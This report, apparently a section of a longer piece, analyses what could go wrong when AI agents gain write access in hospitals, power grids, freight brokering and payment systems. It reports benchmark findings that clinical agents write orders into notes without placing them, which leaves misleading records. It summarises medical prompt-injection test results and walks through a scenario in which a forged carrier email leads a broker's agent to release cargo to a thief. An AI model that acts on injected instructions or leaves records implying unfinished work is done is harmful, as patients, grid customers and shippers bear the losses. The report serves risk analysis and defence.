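### Unfinished tasks and harmful actions

Researchers test clinical agents on simulated patients and copies of records. The main score is usually the share of tasks an agent completes, which is a poor guide to how much harm the agent would do in the tasks it fails.

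*MedAgentBench* (2025) set the pattern for these tests, with 300 tasks written by clinicians, 100 patient profiles and more than 700,000 records behind a FHIR interface. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested two openly available models on a slightly extended version, and they passed 48% and 45% of their runs. Ghafouri also found that only three of the original tasks require a medication order, and that the server acknowledges orders without saving them. Ghafouri then took 38 correct runs, deleted the laboratory check that should come before the order, and left the order in place. The benchmark's grader passed all 38. An agent could therefore score well while ordering potassium for patients without checking their potassium levels.

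*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) fixed the problem of unsaved orders by having the agent work in a private copy of a record system that saves its changes. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between family doctors and specialists, span 21 specialties and take 27 tool calls on average. Scripts and AI graders check 670 checkpoints, including whether the right order exists with the right drug and dose.

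The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. It often failed a task it had completed before, so a single successful trial doesn't show that an agent is reliable. These scores date from spring 2026, and newer models may well do better.

Most of the failures that Liu and colleagues describe are omissions. On average, half of the failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. In a closer comparison of two leading models, the agents seldom reached an outright wrong conclusion but often left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the right order in the clinical note but never created it.

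An agent that leaves a task unfinished can cause harm if the record makes the task look finished, even though the agent has changed nothing in the patient's treatment. If a note includes a blood thinner in the plan but the agent hasn't placed the order, a doctor on the next shift may assume that the patient is getting the drug.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, measure harmful decisions more directly. They built 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners (GPs). An agent may question a simulated patient, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer to a specialist. Chen and colleagues describe the ideal agent as one whose policy π solves a constrained problem:

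maximise J_R(π), subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ ε_k for every cost k

Here J_R is the expected reward for good diagnosis, treatment and choice of care. Each J_Ck is the expected amount of something the agent must limit, such as missed referrals or money spent on tests, and ε_k is that limit. The constraint prevents an agent from making up for missed referrals with enough correct diagnoses, as it could if the score only subtracted a penalty for each miss.

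None of the 16 models came close to referring patients safely. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy (70%), but it failed to refer 67% of the patients who needed a specialist. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer referrals (40%), but it referred 72% of the patients a GP could have treated. Chen and colleagues also trained a small model with the constraint built in, but its missed referrals fell only from 90% to 82%.

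As the number of actions available to the models grew from two to all six, their diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points, even though the researchers supplied upfront any evidence the agent could not yet gather. A model's score on medical exam questions is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform with a full set of tools. The referral results are less general, because the patients were simulated and the right answer depended on one care network's practices. The agents also did not write to a record system.

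*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes another test, which combines vague requests from doctors, ambiguous patients and tool use on records. Even the strongest models in it were far from reliable.

### Hostile text in medical documents

These benchmarks use documents that no one has tampered with. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests what happens when someone has tampered with the material. Its Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark has 9,697 items, built from medical exam and research questions. Most are harmless or borderline questions included for comparison. In 644 items the user's own question contains the attack, and in 582 the attack is in an accompanying document, such as a false update to a treatment guideline.

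An AI judge rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The main measure is the share of answers given under attack that are rated 3 or higher, meaning serious clinical harm. Across 13 models without added defences, this share ranged from 1.6% to 64% when the attack was in a document and from 64% to 99% when it was in the question. The document figures are more relevant to the referral letter, because in that case the user is honest and the attack is in the letter.

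Simple defences had mixed effects. An instruction to put the system's rules above any retrieved text reduced serious harm caused by documents from 7.8% to 1.6% in one model, but raised it from 64% to 72% in another. Specialised medical training did not reliably help either, and several of the medical models were among the worst.

The percentages call for caution. Lee and colleagues tested older open models, each on only about 130 attacks. They counted an answer as unsafe whenever they could not parse the judge's verdict, which happened in 27% of cases, so the true rates may be much lower. Every document attack also started with the false document already in the model's input. Most importantly, the models wrote text answers rather than orders. The benchmark shows that false documents can lead some models to give dangerous advice, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would enter that advice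 in a patient's record.

### Ventilation, power and doors

Hospitals use ventilation to control infection. Fans keep the air pressure in an operating theatre higher than in the corridor to keep germs out, and the pressure in a tuberculosis patient's isolation room lower to keep germs in. Suppose an energy-saving agent is allowed to reduce airflow in empty rooms, and its schedule still lists an isolation room as empty ten minutes after staff admitted a patient. By reducing the airflow there, the agent would let infected air into the corridor while acting within its permission.

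Changes to power and door locks can also be safe at one time and dangerous at another. A generator test is routine unless surgery is under way in a room on that circuit. A locked door may protect a newborn ward at night but trap people in a fire. The agents in the Utah pilots and the clinical benchmarks have no access to such equipment, so these risks are inferred from how the buildings work, not from any recorded incident. Hospitals can reduce them with controls that the agent cannot change, such as a fixed minimum airflow or a fire alarm that unlocks the doors directly.

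### Has an agent harmed a patient?

None of these pilots or studies documents harm to a patient from an agent's write access. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic also gave the office its own analyses of cases where the agent and its supervising clinicians disagreed, in which it rated the risk as minor-to-moderate or lower. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

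This record is reassuring about renewals that a practitioner approves one by one. It doesn't show how safe the agent would be without that approval, since practitioners may have stopped the errors that would have caused harm. Hospitals could also fail to recognise harm caused by an agent. If an agent changes an order in a doctor's session, the incident report may attribute the error to the doctor, and nobody would count it as a failure of the agent.

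## What could go wrong on a power grid?

Grid operators have much less time than hospital staff to catch an agent's mistake. A wrong medication order has no effect until a nurse acts on it, but a command to open a circuit breaker takes effect in a fraction of a second, and the electricity immediately shifts to other lines.

### What a control room does

A grid has a transmission network, which carries power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution networks, which deliver it to homes and businesses. The operators who run the transmission network must keep supply equal to demand from second to second, because the grid stores almost no energy. If supply falls short, the frequency drops. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and a drop of 0.2 hertz is a major event, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho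 National Laboratory.

Operators also keep the flow on every line below a limit. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and it may touch a tree and short-circuit.

Finally, the grid has to survive the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, and reliability standards make it binding in North America. To test it, a program removes one element at a time from a computer model of the grid and calculates the new flows. Let f_j be the flow on line j, F_j its limit, and d_jk the share of line k's flow that moves to line j when line k opens. The grid can lose line k without an overload if

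|f_j + d_jk · f_k| ≤ F_j for every other line j

This is an approximation, and operators check voltages as well. If the test fails, they change the output of power plants until it passes.

### What an agent could change

An agent could have write access to several systems that affect this work:

- **Outage scheduling** records when equipment will be out of service for maintenance. An agent might approve two outages that are safe separately but leave a city dependent on one line if they overlap.
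- **Market bids** offer a plant's power at a price. A wrong bid could commit the plant to output it can't deliver.
- **Dispatch** tells generators how much to produce. A wrong instruction could overload a line or use up the reserve that operators keep for emergencies.
- **Switching** opens and closes breakers. A wrong command could cut off customers, or send power into a line that a crew is repairing.
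- **Output limits** cap what solar farms and batteries feed into the grid. A wrong limit on many sites at once could have the same effect as losing a power station.

The first two are entries in business systems, and other people or programs usually process them before anything physical happens. Dispatch instructions, switching commands and output limits can go directly to equipment.

### Where AI runs today

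AI is already used at most levels of the Purdue model, but mainly for advice. In examples from CISA and its partners, some local controllers at level 1 run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads. At levels 2 and 3, predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and suggest actions to operators.

Language-model agents usually stay in the business networks, but the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has brought them closer to the control room. CAISO runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. In that wider role, it receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare handling these requests to airport security, because staff must verify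 every entry and a single error can have serious consequences.

CAISO uses agents built by the software company OATI to help with these reviews. In July 2025 operators were still testing four agents one at a time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A year later the system was in daily use. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three agents: one writes a nightly report on the next day's outages, one answers questions about procedures, and one monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Each night the system analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, while a full review of a day's outages takes analysts about 40 hours.

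These agents make recommendations to human reviewers, who decide. The agents OATI calls autonomous can start an analysis when something happens on the grid, but they can't approve an outage. Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, gives figures for speed but none for how often the agents miss a problem. The miss rate will matter more as reviewers come to rely on the nightly reports.

Other deployments are further from live control. Southern California Edison's chatbot, Orca, answers engineers' questions about the utility's communications network. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning how to connect new plants and customers. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) finds that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven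 or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This attribution loss would be much more serious if the system could operate breakers.

Entergy Louisiana's AI system uses smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failure, and it can reroute power or send out crews. According to figures that Stewart and colleagues repeat from an industry news site, it has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost supply. The system shows that utilities will let AI act on a distribution network when the task is narrow, but it is weak evidence about language-model agents, whose tasks are much broader.

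### Agents that act in simulation

Researchers give agents more freedom on simulated grids. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a system built at Argonne National Laboratory, lets a user ask an agent to raise demand in one place or remove a line. The agent changes the model of the grid, runs an established engineering program to calculate the result, and explains it in plain language. Every language model the researchers tested succeeded in all its runs when asked to find the cheapest workable generator settings for a standard 118-node test network.

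In that task, the engineering program does the hard part. Agents do less well when they have to diagnose and fix a problem. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, tested GridDebugAgent on 39 simulated cases in which the grid had to cope with a failure. It repaired 17 of them and reduced the total number of violated limits by 52%. In a simulation, a failed repair does no harm and the agent can try again. On a live grid, each attempt would change the power flows that the next attempt had to deal with.

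Rojas and colleagues also warn that a language model without such a program can write a fluent, confident-sounding dispatch plan that breaks physical limits. They propose that an agent report a number only if a trusted program calculated it and it passed a separate check. This would prevent many invented numbers, but an agent could still accurately carry out the wrong instruction.

### Opening the wrong line

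Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can safely carry 500 MW. The grid meets the N-1 criterion because if one line failed, the other two would carry 450 MW each. Then lightning damages line 1, and its breakers open automatically.

The city still has power, but would lose it if another line failed. Operators start up power plants inside the city to reduce the flow on the two remaining lines. This will take about half an hour. Meanwhile, a dispatcher writes a work order to isolate the damaged line for repair, but types "line 2" instead of "line 1". An agent with permission to switch lines reads the order and disconnects line 2.

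| Moment | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 300 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW |
| After the lightning strike | 0 | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| After the agent's command | 0 | 0 | 900 MW |

Line 3 now carries 180% of its limit. The control system had authenticated the agent, confirmed that it was allowed to operate the breakers on line 2, and carried out a valid command. An attacker could have caused the same result by changing one digit in the work order.

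On a calm day, the same typing error would have left the city with two lines at 450 MW each, and an operator could have reconnected line 2. But urgent repair orders tend to arrive when the grid is weak, because the damage that prompts them also uses up the spare capacity.

Power divides less evenly in a real network because the split depends on the electrical properties of each route. Jin and colleagues describe how removing the line between nodes 54 and 59 in the 118-node test network pushes two other lines to 118% and 121% of their limits and lowers the voltage at one node to about 93% of normal. An agent that checked only the line it was about to open would miss the overloads and the voltage drop.

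The agent could have found the overload with a consequence check. Before an action is released, this check tests, outside the AI model, the state the action would produce. The check would need current data, though. If its model of the grid still showed line 1 in service, it would predict a safe 450 MW on each remaining line and approve the command. On the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory similarly warned that stale data could lead agents to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

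A rule that agents may never open a heavily loaded line would also have prevented the mistake, but it would stop them from opening one when that is the safe choice. California utilities, for example, cut power in dry, windy weather so that their equipment doesn't start wildfires.

Closing a line can be more dangerous to people than opening one. If the agent later tried to restore supply by closing line 1, it could electrocute the repair crew. Utilities protect crews with physical locks and tags on the equipment, which workers check by hand. An agent can't remove a physical lock, but it could bypass a safeguard that exists only as an entry in software it can edit.

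### What the protective relays would do

Protective relays measure current, voltage or frequency locally and open breakers when the readings become dangerous. They need no instruction from the control room, so they would act regardless of what the agent did next.

A relay would disconnect line 3, either within seconds if the heavy flow resembled a short circuit or later if the hot line sagged into a tree. That would prevent further damage to the line but cut the city's last connection. If the city had its own power plants, demand would suddenly far exceed what they could supply, and the frequency would drop. Other relays would then disconnect whole neighbourhoods to reduce demand. If they reduced it enough in time, part of the city would keep its power. Otherwise, relays at the power plants would disconnect the generators to protect them, and the whole city would lose power.

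In a larger network, the 900 MW could shift to longer routes through neighbouring regions and overload lines there. As each line disconnects, the others carry more. In August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees within about an hour, while a software fault had disabled the control room's alarms. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

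Relays therefore limit the damage from a bad command but do not stop the command. The relays on line 2 would have detected nothing wrong before the agent opened the line, because it was healthy and within its limit. Relays mainly protect equipment, sometimes by cutting off customers.

Protective devices are independent of the agent only if it cannot change their settings. Some developers want AI to adjust those settings as conditions change, since fixed settings may work poorly on a grid with a lot of solar power. An agent with that access could disconnect the wrong line and also weaken the devices that should contain the damage.

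### Fleets of small devices

A different problem on the distribution network is that one company may control a great many home batteries, car chargers and rooftop solar inverters, each too small to matter to the grid on its own. The devices typically connect over the internet to the manufacturer's servers, known as a vendor cloud. A utility or energy company sends its request to that cloud, which passes it on to the devices. One credential may be enough to control the whole fleet.

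A fleet of 100,000 home batteries, each able to charge or discharge at 5 kW, can supply 500 MW during the evening peak. If an agent mistakenly reverses the schedule and the batteries charge instead, the grid loses the planned 500 MW and has to supply another 500 MW. This 1,000 MW swing is larger than the flow to the city in the earlier example.

Every battery would still be within its own limits, so checks on individual devices cannot catch this cumulative excess. Scope loss could also cause it, if the utility wanted to use batteries in one overloaded district but the vendor cloud received only a command and a credential valid for every battery.

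Local protection would only partly help. A fuse can protect a street's transformer, and an inverter can disconnect itself if the voltage or frequency goes out of range, but neither device measures what the whole fleet is doing. Thousands of inverters that disconnect at the same threshold could make a disturbance worse. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage as an operational risk of AI on the grid.

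Recovery could also be slow. Control room operators would see a sudden change in demand without knowing the cause, and they might have no access to the vendor cloud. They would have to reach the vendor and persuade it to cancel the command while also finding replacement power. Small utilities are poorly placed to arrange this in advance because, as Stewart and colleagues observe, they often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have suppliers change them.

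The number of devices that could run AI is already large. The meter company Itron is adding AI processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices at the edge of the grid. Possible uses include local forecasts and voltage control. OATI says the AI layer it built for the CAISO pilot is also meant to support its products for energy trading and for managing batteries and solar power. The AI in those products could go from giving advice to taking action with little change.

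### Idaho National Laboratory's ranking

To compare such uses, Stewart and colleagues took 11 applications of AI on the grid and considered what would happen if each one failed or came under attack in ten different ways. They judged the results by criteria such as the size and length of an outage, the danger to people, damage to equipment and cost. They also rated the consequences of not using AI for some of the same tasks. Three of their examples show how much the balance varies:

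| Task | If the AI fails or is attacked | If the utility does without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting maintenance needs | Lowest | Low |
| Locating faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Controlling the grid autonomously | Highest | Moderate |

Autonomous control here means that AI changes protection settings and responds to disturbances in real time. In one example, false frequency data leads the AI to split the grid or reconnect it at the wrong moment. On these ratings, utilities have a better case for using AI to find faults than to control the grid, because control carries the most risk and they lose less by delaying it. That could change, since Stewart and colleagues expect the grid to become too complex for people to manage unaided.

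The ranking is based on expert judgement and includes no estimates of how likely each failure is. Stewart and colleagues caution that the same use of AI could rank as moderate at one utility and high at another, depending on how each connects the AI to its other systems. Their ten threats come from a list of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as false input data and stolen models. The list omits excess permissions and honest mistakes in work orders, so a utility could defend against all ten threats and still give an agent unneeded access to breakers.

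In laboratory tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, AI agents navigated unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). An agent with write access to a power grid may also be able to find its way around systems it hasn't seen before.

Stewart and colleagues recommend human supervision for any AI that controls a transmission breaker, but would let AI text customers about outages on its own. They suggest that utilities first run a new system alongside their operators without letting it act, then have people approve its recommendations, and automate particular functions only after it has met a clear standard, such as being correct 99% of the time. At that rate, an agent that handled 500 requests a night would still make about five mistakes every night, and the average doesn't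 show whether any would be as serious as opening line 2.

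## What could go wrong in freight scheduling?

An agent that arranges freight pick-ups has to work out whether to trust the company collecting the load, which the shipper may not have heard of until that morning. A utility, by contrast, knows which breakers its agent can reach and who owns them.

### Who acts on whom

A shipper is a company with goods to move. Many shippers hire a broker, which usually owns no trucks, to find a carrier that does. The carrier's driver picks up the goods at the shipper's warehouse and takes them to the receiver. Goods that travel by sea or rail also pass through a terminal, which gives each truck a time slot and typically releases a container only to a driver who has the right code.

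These companies keep separate records and tell one another about changes by email, phone and web portal. A single entry by a broker's AI agent can therefore create work for people at several other firms.

| What the agent writes | Who acts on it | What a wrong entry could do |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Shipper | Commit the broker to a price below its costs |
| Load tender (the offer of a job) | Carrier | Send a truck to collect a load that another carrier already has |
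| Carrier assignment | Warehouse and carrier | Hand the goods to an unsafe or dishonest carrier |
| Pick-up appointment | Driver and warehouse | Leave a truck waiting while food spoils |
| Delivery address | Driver | Take the goods to a thief |
| Release code | Warehouse or terminal | Let the wrong driver leave with the goods |
| Invoice | Shipper's accounts office | Send the payment to the wrong company |

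Staff can easily correct most of these entries before a truck moves. A release code is much harder to take back, because the goods may be gone within minutes of its use.

### What the brokers' agents do

C.H. Robinson, one of the world's largest logistics companies, uses AI agents to quote prices, process orders, find trucks and set delivery appointments, according to Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*. By December 2025 it had used them for more than 3 million shipping tasks, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025). Chief executive Dave Bozeman says in McKinsey's *The Exchange* that the company has automated appointments at 43,000 locations.

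In November 2026 C.H. Robinson extended its agents to sea and air freight. *C.H. Robinson expands AI into ocean, air & customs* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers. Each quote takes two or three minutes, whereas staff used to need a day for air freight and two or three days for sea freight. Other agents have started processing the thousands of booking requests that arrive each week. Some tasks involve more than a dozen agents, so scope loss could occur at many points.

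Before it had agents, the freight broker C.H. Robinson spent about ten years on digital forms and data links but automated only about 5% of its sea and air booking requests. Mike Neill, its chief technology officer, told Salivio that this was because the customer gets the quote but the customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer might have 50 suppliers. Agents can handle whatever format those suppliers use, but this also means they act on messages from people who are not the broker's customers.

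Smaller firms are going further. *美國 Fura Freight：AI 明年將包辦九成貨運預訂* (葉, 2026) reports that Fura Freight's agent, Donna, already handles over 40% of the company's bookings, and that the company expects 90% by the end of 2027. Donna makes and answers calls, negotiates rates and completes the booking, and a team leader confirms the negotiated result. That puts it at about level 3 on the scale of autonomy, if the software does wait for the team leader. Fura's revenue figures imply a staff of only about 40, so team leaders could start confirming hastily as the bookings grow. Loadsmart (2026) sells agents that carry out freight work from start to finish inside the shipper's systems.

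C.H. Robinson's agents probably have more freedom in some tasks. In C.H. Robinson (2024), the company described turning emails into 5,500 shipment orders a day, in 90 seconds each, which leaves little time for a person to check them. Customers seem to benefit. In the company's analysis of truckload shipments, those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average, though the agents may have received the easier orders. All these figures come from the companies, and they measure volume and speed but don't measure errors.

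### Authority between strangers

No single organisation issues and cancels logins for the hundreds of thousands of companies that trade freight, as a hospital does for its doctors. An American broker typically looks up a carrier's registration number with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), confirms its insurance, and checks that the caller's phone number or email address matches the registered one. Anyone can quote a registration number, because the register is public. Matching contact details are better evidence, but thieves have learned to change the details on the register.

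The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how thieves steal freight by posing as real carriers. They email a carrier a link that installs remote-access software on its computers, then change its contact details with the FMCSA and accept loads in its name. They pass each load to another carrier without permission (double-brokering) and alter the shipping documents so that the driver, who may suspect nothing, takes the goods to a new destination. The real carrier may learn of the theft only when brokers call about missing loads.

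If a thief had changed a carrier's phone number in the register, an agent that checked it would find the thief's number and treat it as confirmation. Checking more databases doesn't always help. *State of Fraud in the Industry* (2025), by the Transportation Intermediaries Association, a trade body for brokers, describes one such theft. A small broker, Shine Logistics, chose a carrier with verified insurance and a rating of 95 out of 100. Thieves had stolen that carrier's identity and altered its details on several verification portals, and they disappeared with nearly $291,000 worth of artificial nails. Some criminals buy a real carrier instead, as Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape Through Impersonation* (2026) reports, and then every detail an agent could look up would be genuine.

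The best public counts come from CargoNet, a theft database that the data company Verisk runs for the United States and Canada. It recorded 2,072 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). That is nearly as much as the estimated loss for all of 2025 (Verisk, *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025*, 2026).

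Cargo theft by deception has held fairly steady while other kinds have declined. "Fictitious pickups", in which criminals obtain a shipment by deception, made up 25% of incidents in the third quarter, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Total incidents fell by a third, so the number of fictitious pickups went from roughly 147 to 137. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the second quarter, with 158 fictitious pickups compared with 165 a year earlier.

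A few hundred thefts a year is tiny compared with the 37 million shipments that C.H. Robinson alone says it manages. Attempted fraud is far more common, so an agent that reads a broker's email is likely to encounter it routinely. Highway, which sells carrier checks and supplies the compliance system that Donna uses, says in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Freight Fraud Index Reveals Rise of Carrier-Involved Theft* that it blocked almost 2 million fraudulent emails in 2025, or about 5,400 a day. In the survey behind Overdrive's *Majority of owner-ops victims of freight fraud, broker tricks* (2026), 28% of drivers who own their trucks had hauled a double-brokered load for reduced pay, and 15% had had their business identity stolen.

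### A changed pick-up

Suppose a broker has arranged for a carrier to collect $450,000 worth of computer servers, about the average value of a stolen load in 2026.

1. On Monday the broker's staff check the carrier and book it for Wednesday at noon.
2. On Tuesday night a thief who controls the carrier's email account writes that the truck has broken down. The message gives a new driver, a new number plate and an earlier time, 9 a.m.
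3. The broker's agent compares the load number and the sender's address with the booking. Both match.
4. The agent updates the booking and replies with a release code for the new driver.
5. On Wednesday the warehouse checks the driver's name, plate and code against the updated booking. They match as well.
6. The thief's driver leaves with the servers. The real driver arrives at noon.

The agent is a confused deputy because the thief, who had no authority to release the servers, got it to use the broker's authority. It also had excess permission, since it could both change who collected the load and issue the code that released it. Monday's check was a stale permission because it covered a truck and driver that were no longer coming. If the shipper had forbidden any change of driver without its consent, there was also scope loss, because that limit never reached the warehouse. The log would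 show a routine update from the carrier's own email address, which is attribution loss. Similar messages about several cheaper loads could add cumulative excess.

A prompt injection filter would have little to detect, because trucks do break down and the broker bought the agent partly to handle messages about breakdowns.

The FBI advises companies to verify pick-ups independently by a second method before they release a load. For this booking, someone could call the carrier on the number the broker recorded before the change, and the agent could be blocked from issuing a code until that person confirmed the new driver. But the call might reach the thief, because criminals also break into carriers' internet-based phone systems, according to Verisk.

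The thief could also wait until the real driver had collected the servers, then ask the agent to change the delivery address. Verisk (2026) warns that such a change can bypass controls that cover only the choice of carrier. The release code would not help, because the right driver would already have used it.

Human staff fall for these tricks too, and an agent might do better in some respects. It could compare every change with the original booking, even at busy times. But a trick that works on an agent once may work on every booking it handles.

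Agents could also give thieves more hours to work. Over five years, Verisk counted 55 thefts on the Fridays before Labor Day, 24 on the Saturdays, 28 on the Sundays and 27 on the Labor Day Mondays. Verisk links this pattern to deceptive schemes that need live staff and working phone lines. An agent that answers email all weekend would partly meet that need, although the warehouse would still have to be open.

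Neither the FBI's alert nor Verisk's reports document a theft caused by an AI agent's mistake. They also don't separate booking changes made by software from those made by staff, so the totals could include one that nobody recognised as such a theft.

### When every agent rebooks at once

Agents might also cause trouble in freight without any thief. The following case is a hypothesis, not a record of something that has happened.

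Suppose a storm closes a port, and 900 export containers have to go through two neighbouring terminals instead. Each terminal has 500 free truck appointments, enough between them for every container. Dozens of brokers' agents receive the closure notice at the same moment, and each tries to book appointments at both terminals for each of its containers, in case one terminal gets congested.

The agents for the first 500 containers book two appointments for each, taking all 1,000 and leaving none for the other 400 containers. The fastest agents book first, so garden furniture may have two appointments while medicines have none. The agents later cancel their spare bookings, but many of these cancellations come too late for another truck to reach the terminal in time.

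This is cumulative excess. Every booking was valid, and neither terminal accepted more trucks than it could serve. A terminal could refuse a second appointment for the same container, but it could detect a booking at the other terminal only if the two shared records.

Human dispatchers also make spare bookings, but they might take a day to fill the appointments, which gives a terminal time to ration them. Agents could fill them in minutes. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of purchasing agents makes this plausible, but it did not model ports. Appointment logs from a real closure would be a much better test.

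Mergers could raise or lower the risk. Fisher (2026) reports in *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation* that the deal brings together two of the largest brokerages that own few trucks. More freight might then depend on agents that react alike. But a single large broker could share out scarce appointments among its customers, which separate brokers have little reason to do.

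The 2017 outage at the shipping company Maersk shows roughly what a complete loss of scheduling costs. Malware called NotPetya wiped computers across the company. Its ships could still sail, but staff at several terminals could not tell which containers to release to which trucks, and customers could not make bookings in the usual way. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. No AI agent was involved, and an agent's error would usually spoil only some bookings.

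### Signals and driving hours

An agent that schedules freight does not control how trains and trucks move. On a railway, separate signalling equipment prevents conflicting routes, and many American main lines also have a system that brakes a train automatically if it is about to pass a stop signal. If an agent booked two trains onto the same track at the same time, these safeguards would make one wait.

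Road freight has weaker protection. American truck drivers may generally drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window before they must rest. An electronic device records the hours but doesn't stop the truck. If an agent books a delivery that takes 13 hours of driving, the driver has to refuse it, arrive late or break the law. A long queue at an overloaded terminal makes this worse, because the 14 hours keep running while the truck waits.

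The choice of carrier also affects safety, since some carriers maintain their trucks and train their drivers better than others. In 2026, a US Supreme Court ruling allowed injury lawsuits against brokers to proceed under state law, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026). A broker whose AI agent picks the cheapest available carrier may have to explain that choice in court after a crash.

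## What could go wrong on payment rails?

A payment rail is a system that moves money from one account to another, such as a card network or a bank transfer service. When an AI agent pays the wrong company or buys the wrong thing, the chance of getting the money back depends largely on the rail it used. A merchant can choose to refund a customer on any rail, but rails differ in who can take the money back without the merchant's agreement and how long they have to do it.

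| Rail | Who can reverse a payment | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and debit cards | The bank that issued the card, after the cardholder disputes the charge (the merchant can contest this) | Often about 120 days |
| US automated bank transfers (ACH), money taken from a consumer | The consumer's bank, if the consumer did not authorize the payment | About 60 days |
| ACH, money sent by a company | The company's bank, for a few kinds of error such as a duplicate | Five banking days |
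| Wire transfers | Usually nobody, once the recipient's bank has accepted the money | No fixed period |
| Instant payments, such as FedNow | Nobody; the sender's bank can ask for the money, but the recipient can refuse | Final within seconds |
| Stablecoins | Nobody, though some issuers can freeze the coins | Final within seconds or minutes |

Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. They move on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single bank runs.

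If an agent repeated a payment until it had moved $18,000, as in the earlier example, a company using ACH would have a week to find the duplicates and try to reverse them. With instant payments or stablecoins, the company would have to ask the recipient to send the money back.

### Shopping agents and company agents

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes a separate Google feature that buys things on a store's website at the user's direction. AP2 itself is at an early stage. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to examine for *Beyond the Mandate*, so they built one for their tests.

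Agents also buy data and computing from other software, often through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It had carried about 130 million transactions by May 2026 (Ling, Chen and colleagues, *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, 2026), although monthly volume had fallen since peaking in late 2025.

In a company, an accounts-payable agent compares invoices with orders and pays suppliers, while a treasury agent moves the company's own cash between accounts. Their payments tend to be larger than a consumer's and often go by bank transfer, which is harder to reverse than a card payment. They mostly pay existing suppliers, so a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account is a greater danger than a misleading product page.

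AP2 is designed around a checkout with a merchant, so it suits purchases better than transfers between two accounts of the same company. The security studies of AP2 and x402 also test purchases, so they are only indirect evidence about corporate agents.

### How AP2 authorizes a purchase

In agent payments, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

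AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The user | The merchant |
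| Closed Checkout | The final order, with the merchant's own signature | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | The merchant |
| Open Payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and dates | The user | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Payment | The payee, the amount and the payment method | The user, or the agent if the user is absent | The same companies |

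The credential provider is usually a digital wallet that stores the user's payment methods. In one variant, the company that supplies the agent signs on the user's behalf after the user approves the details.

AP2 includes a sample purchase of limited-edition trainers by an agent whose user has left:

1. The agent drafts open mandates that name the shoe, one merchant and a maximum of $200.
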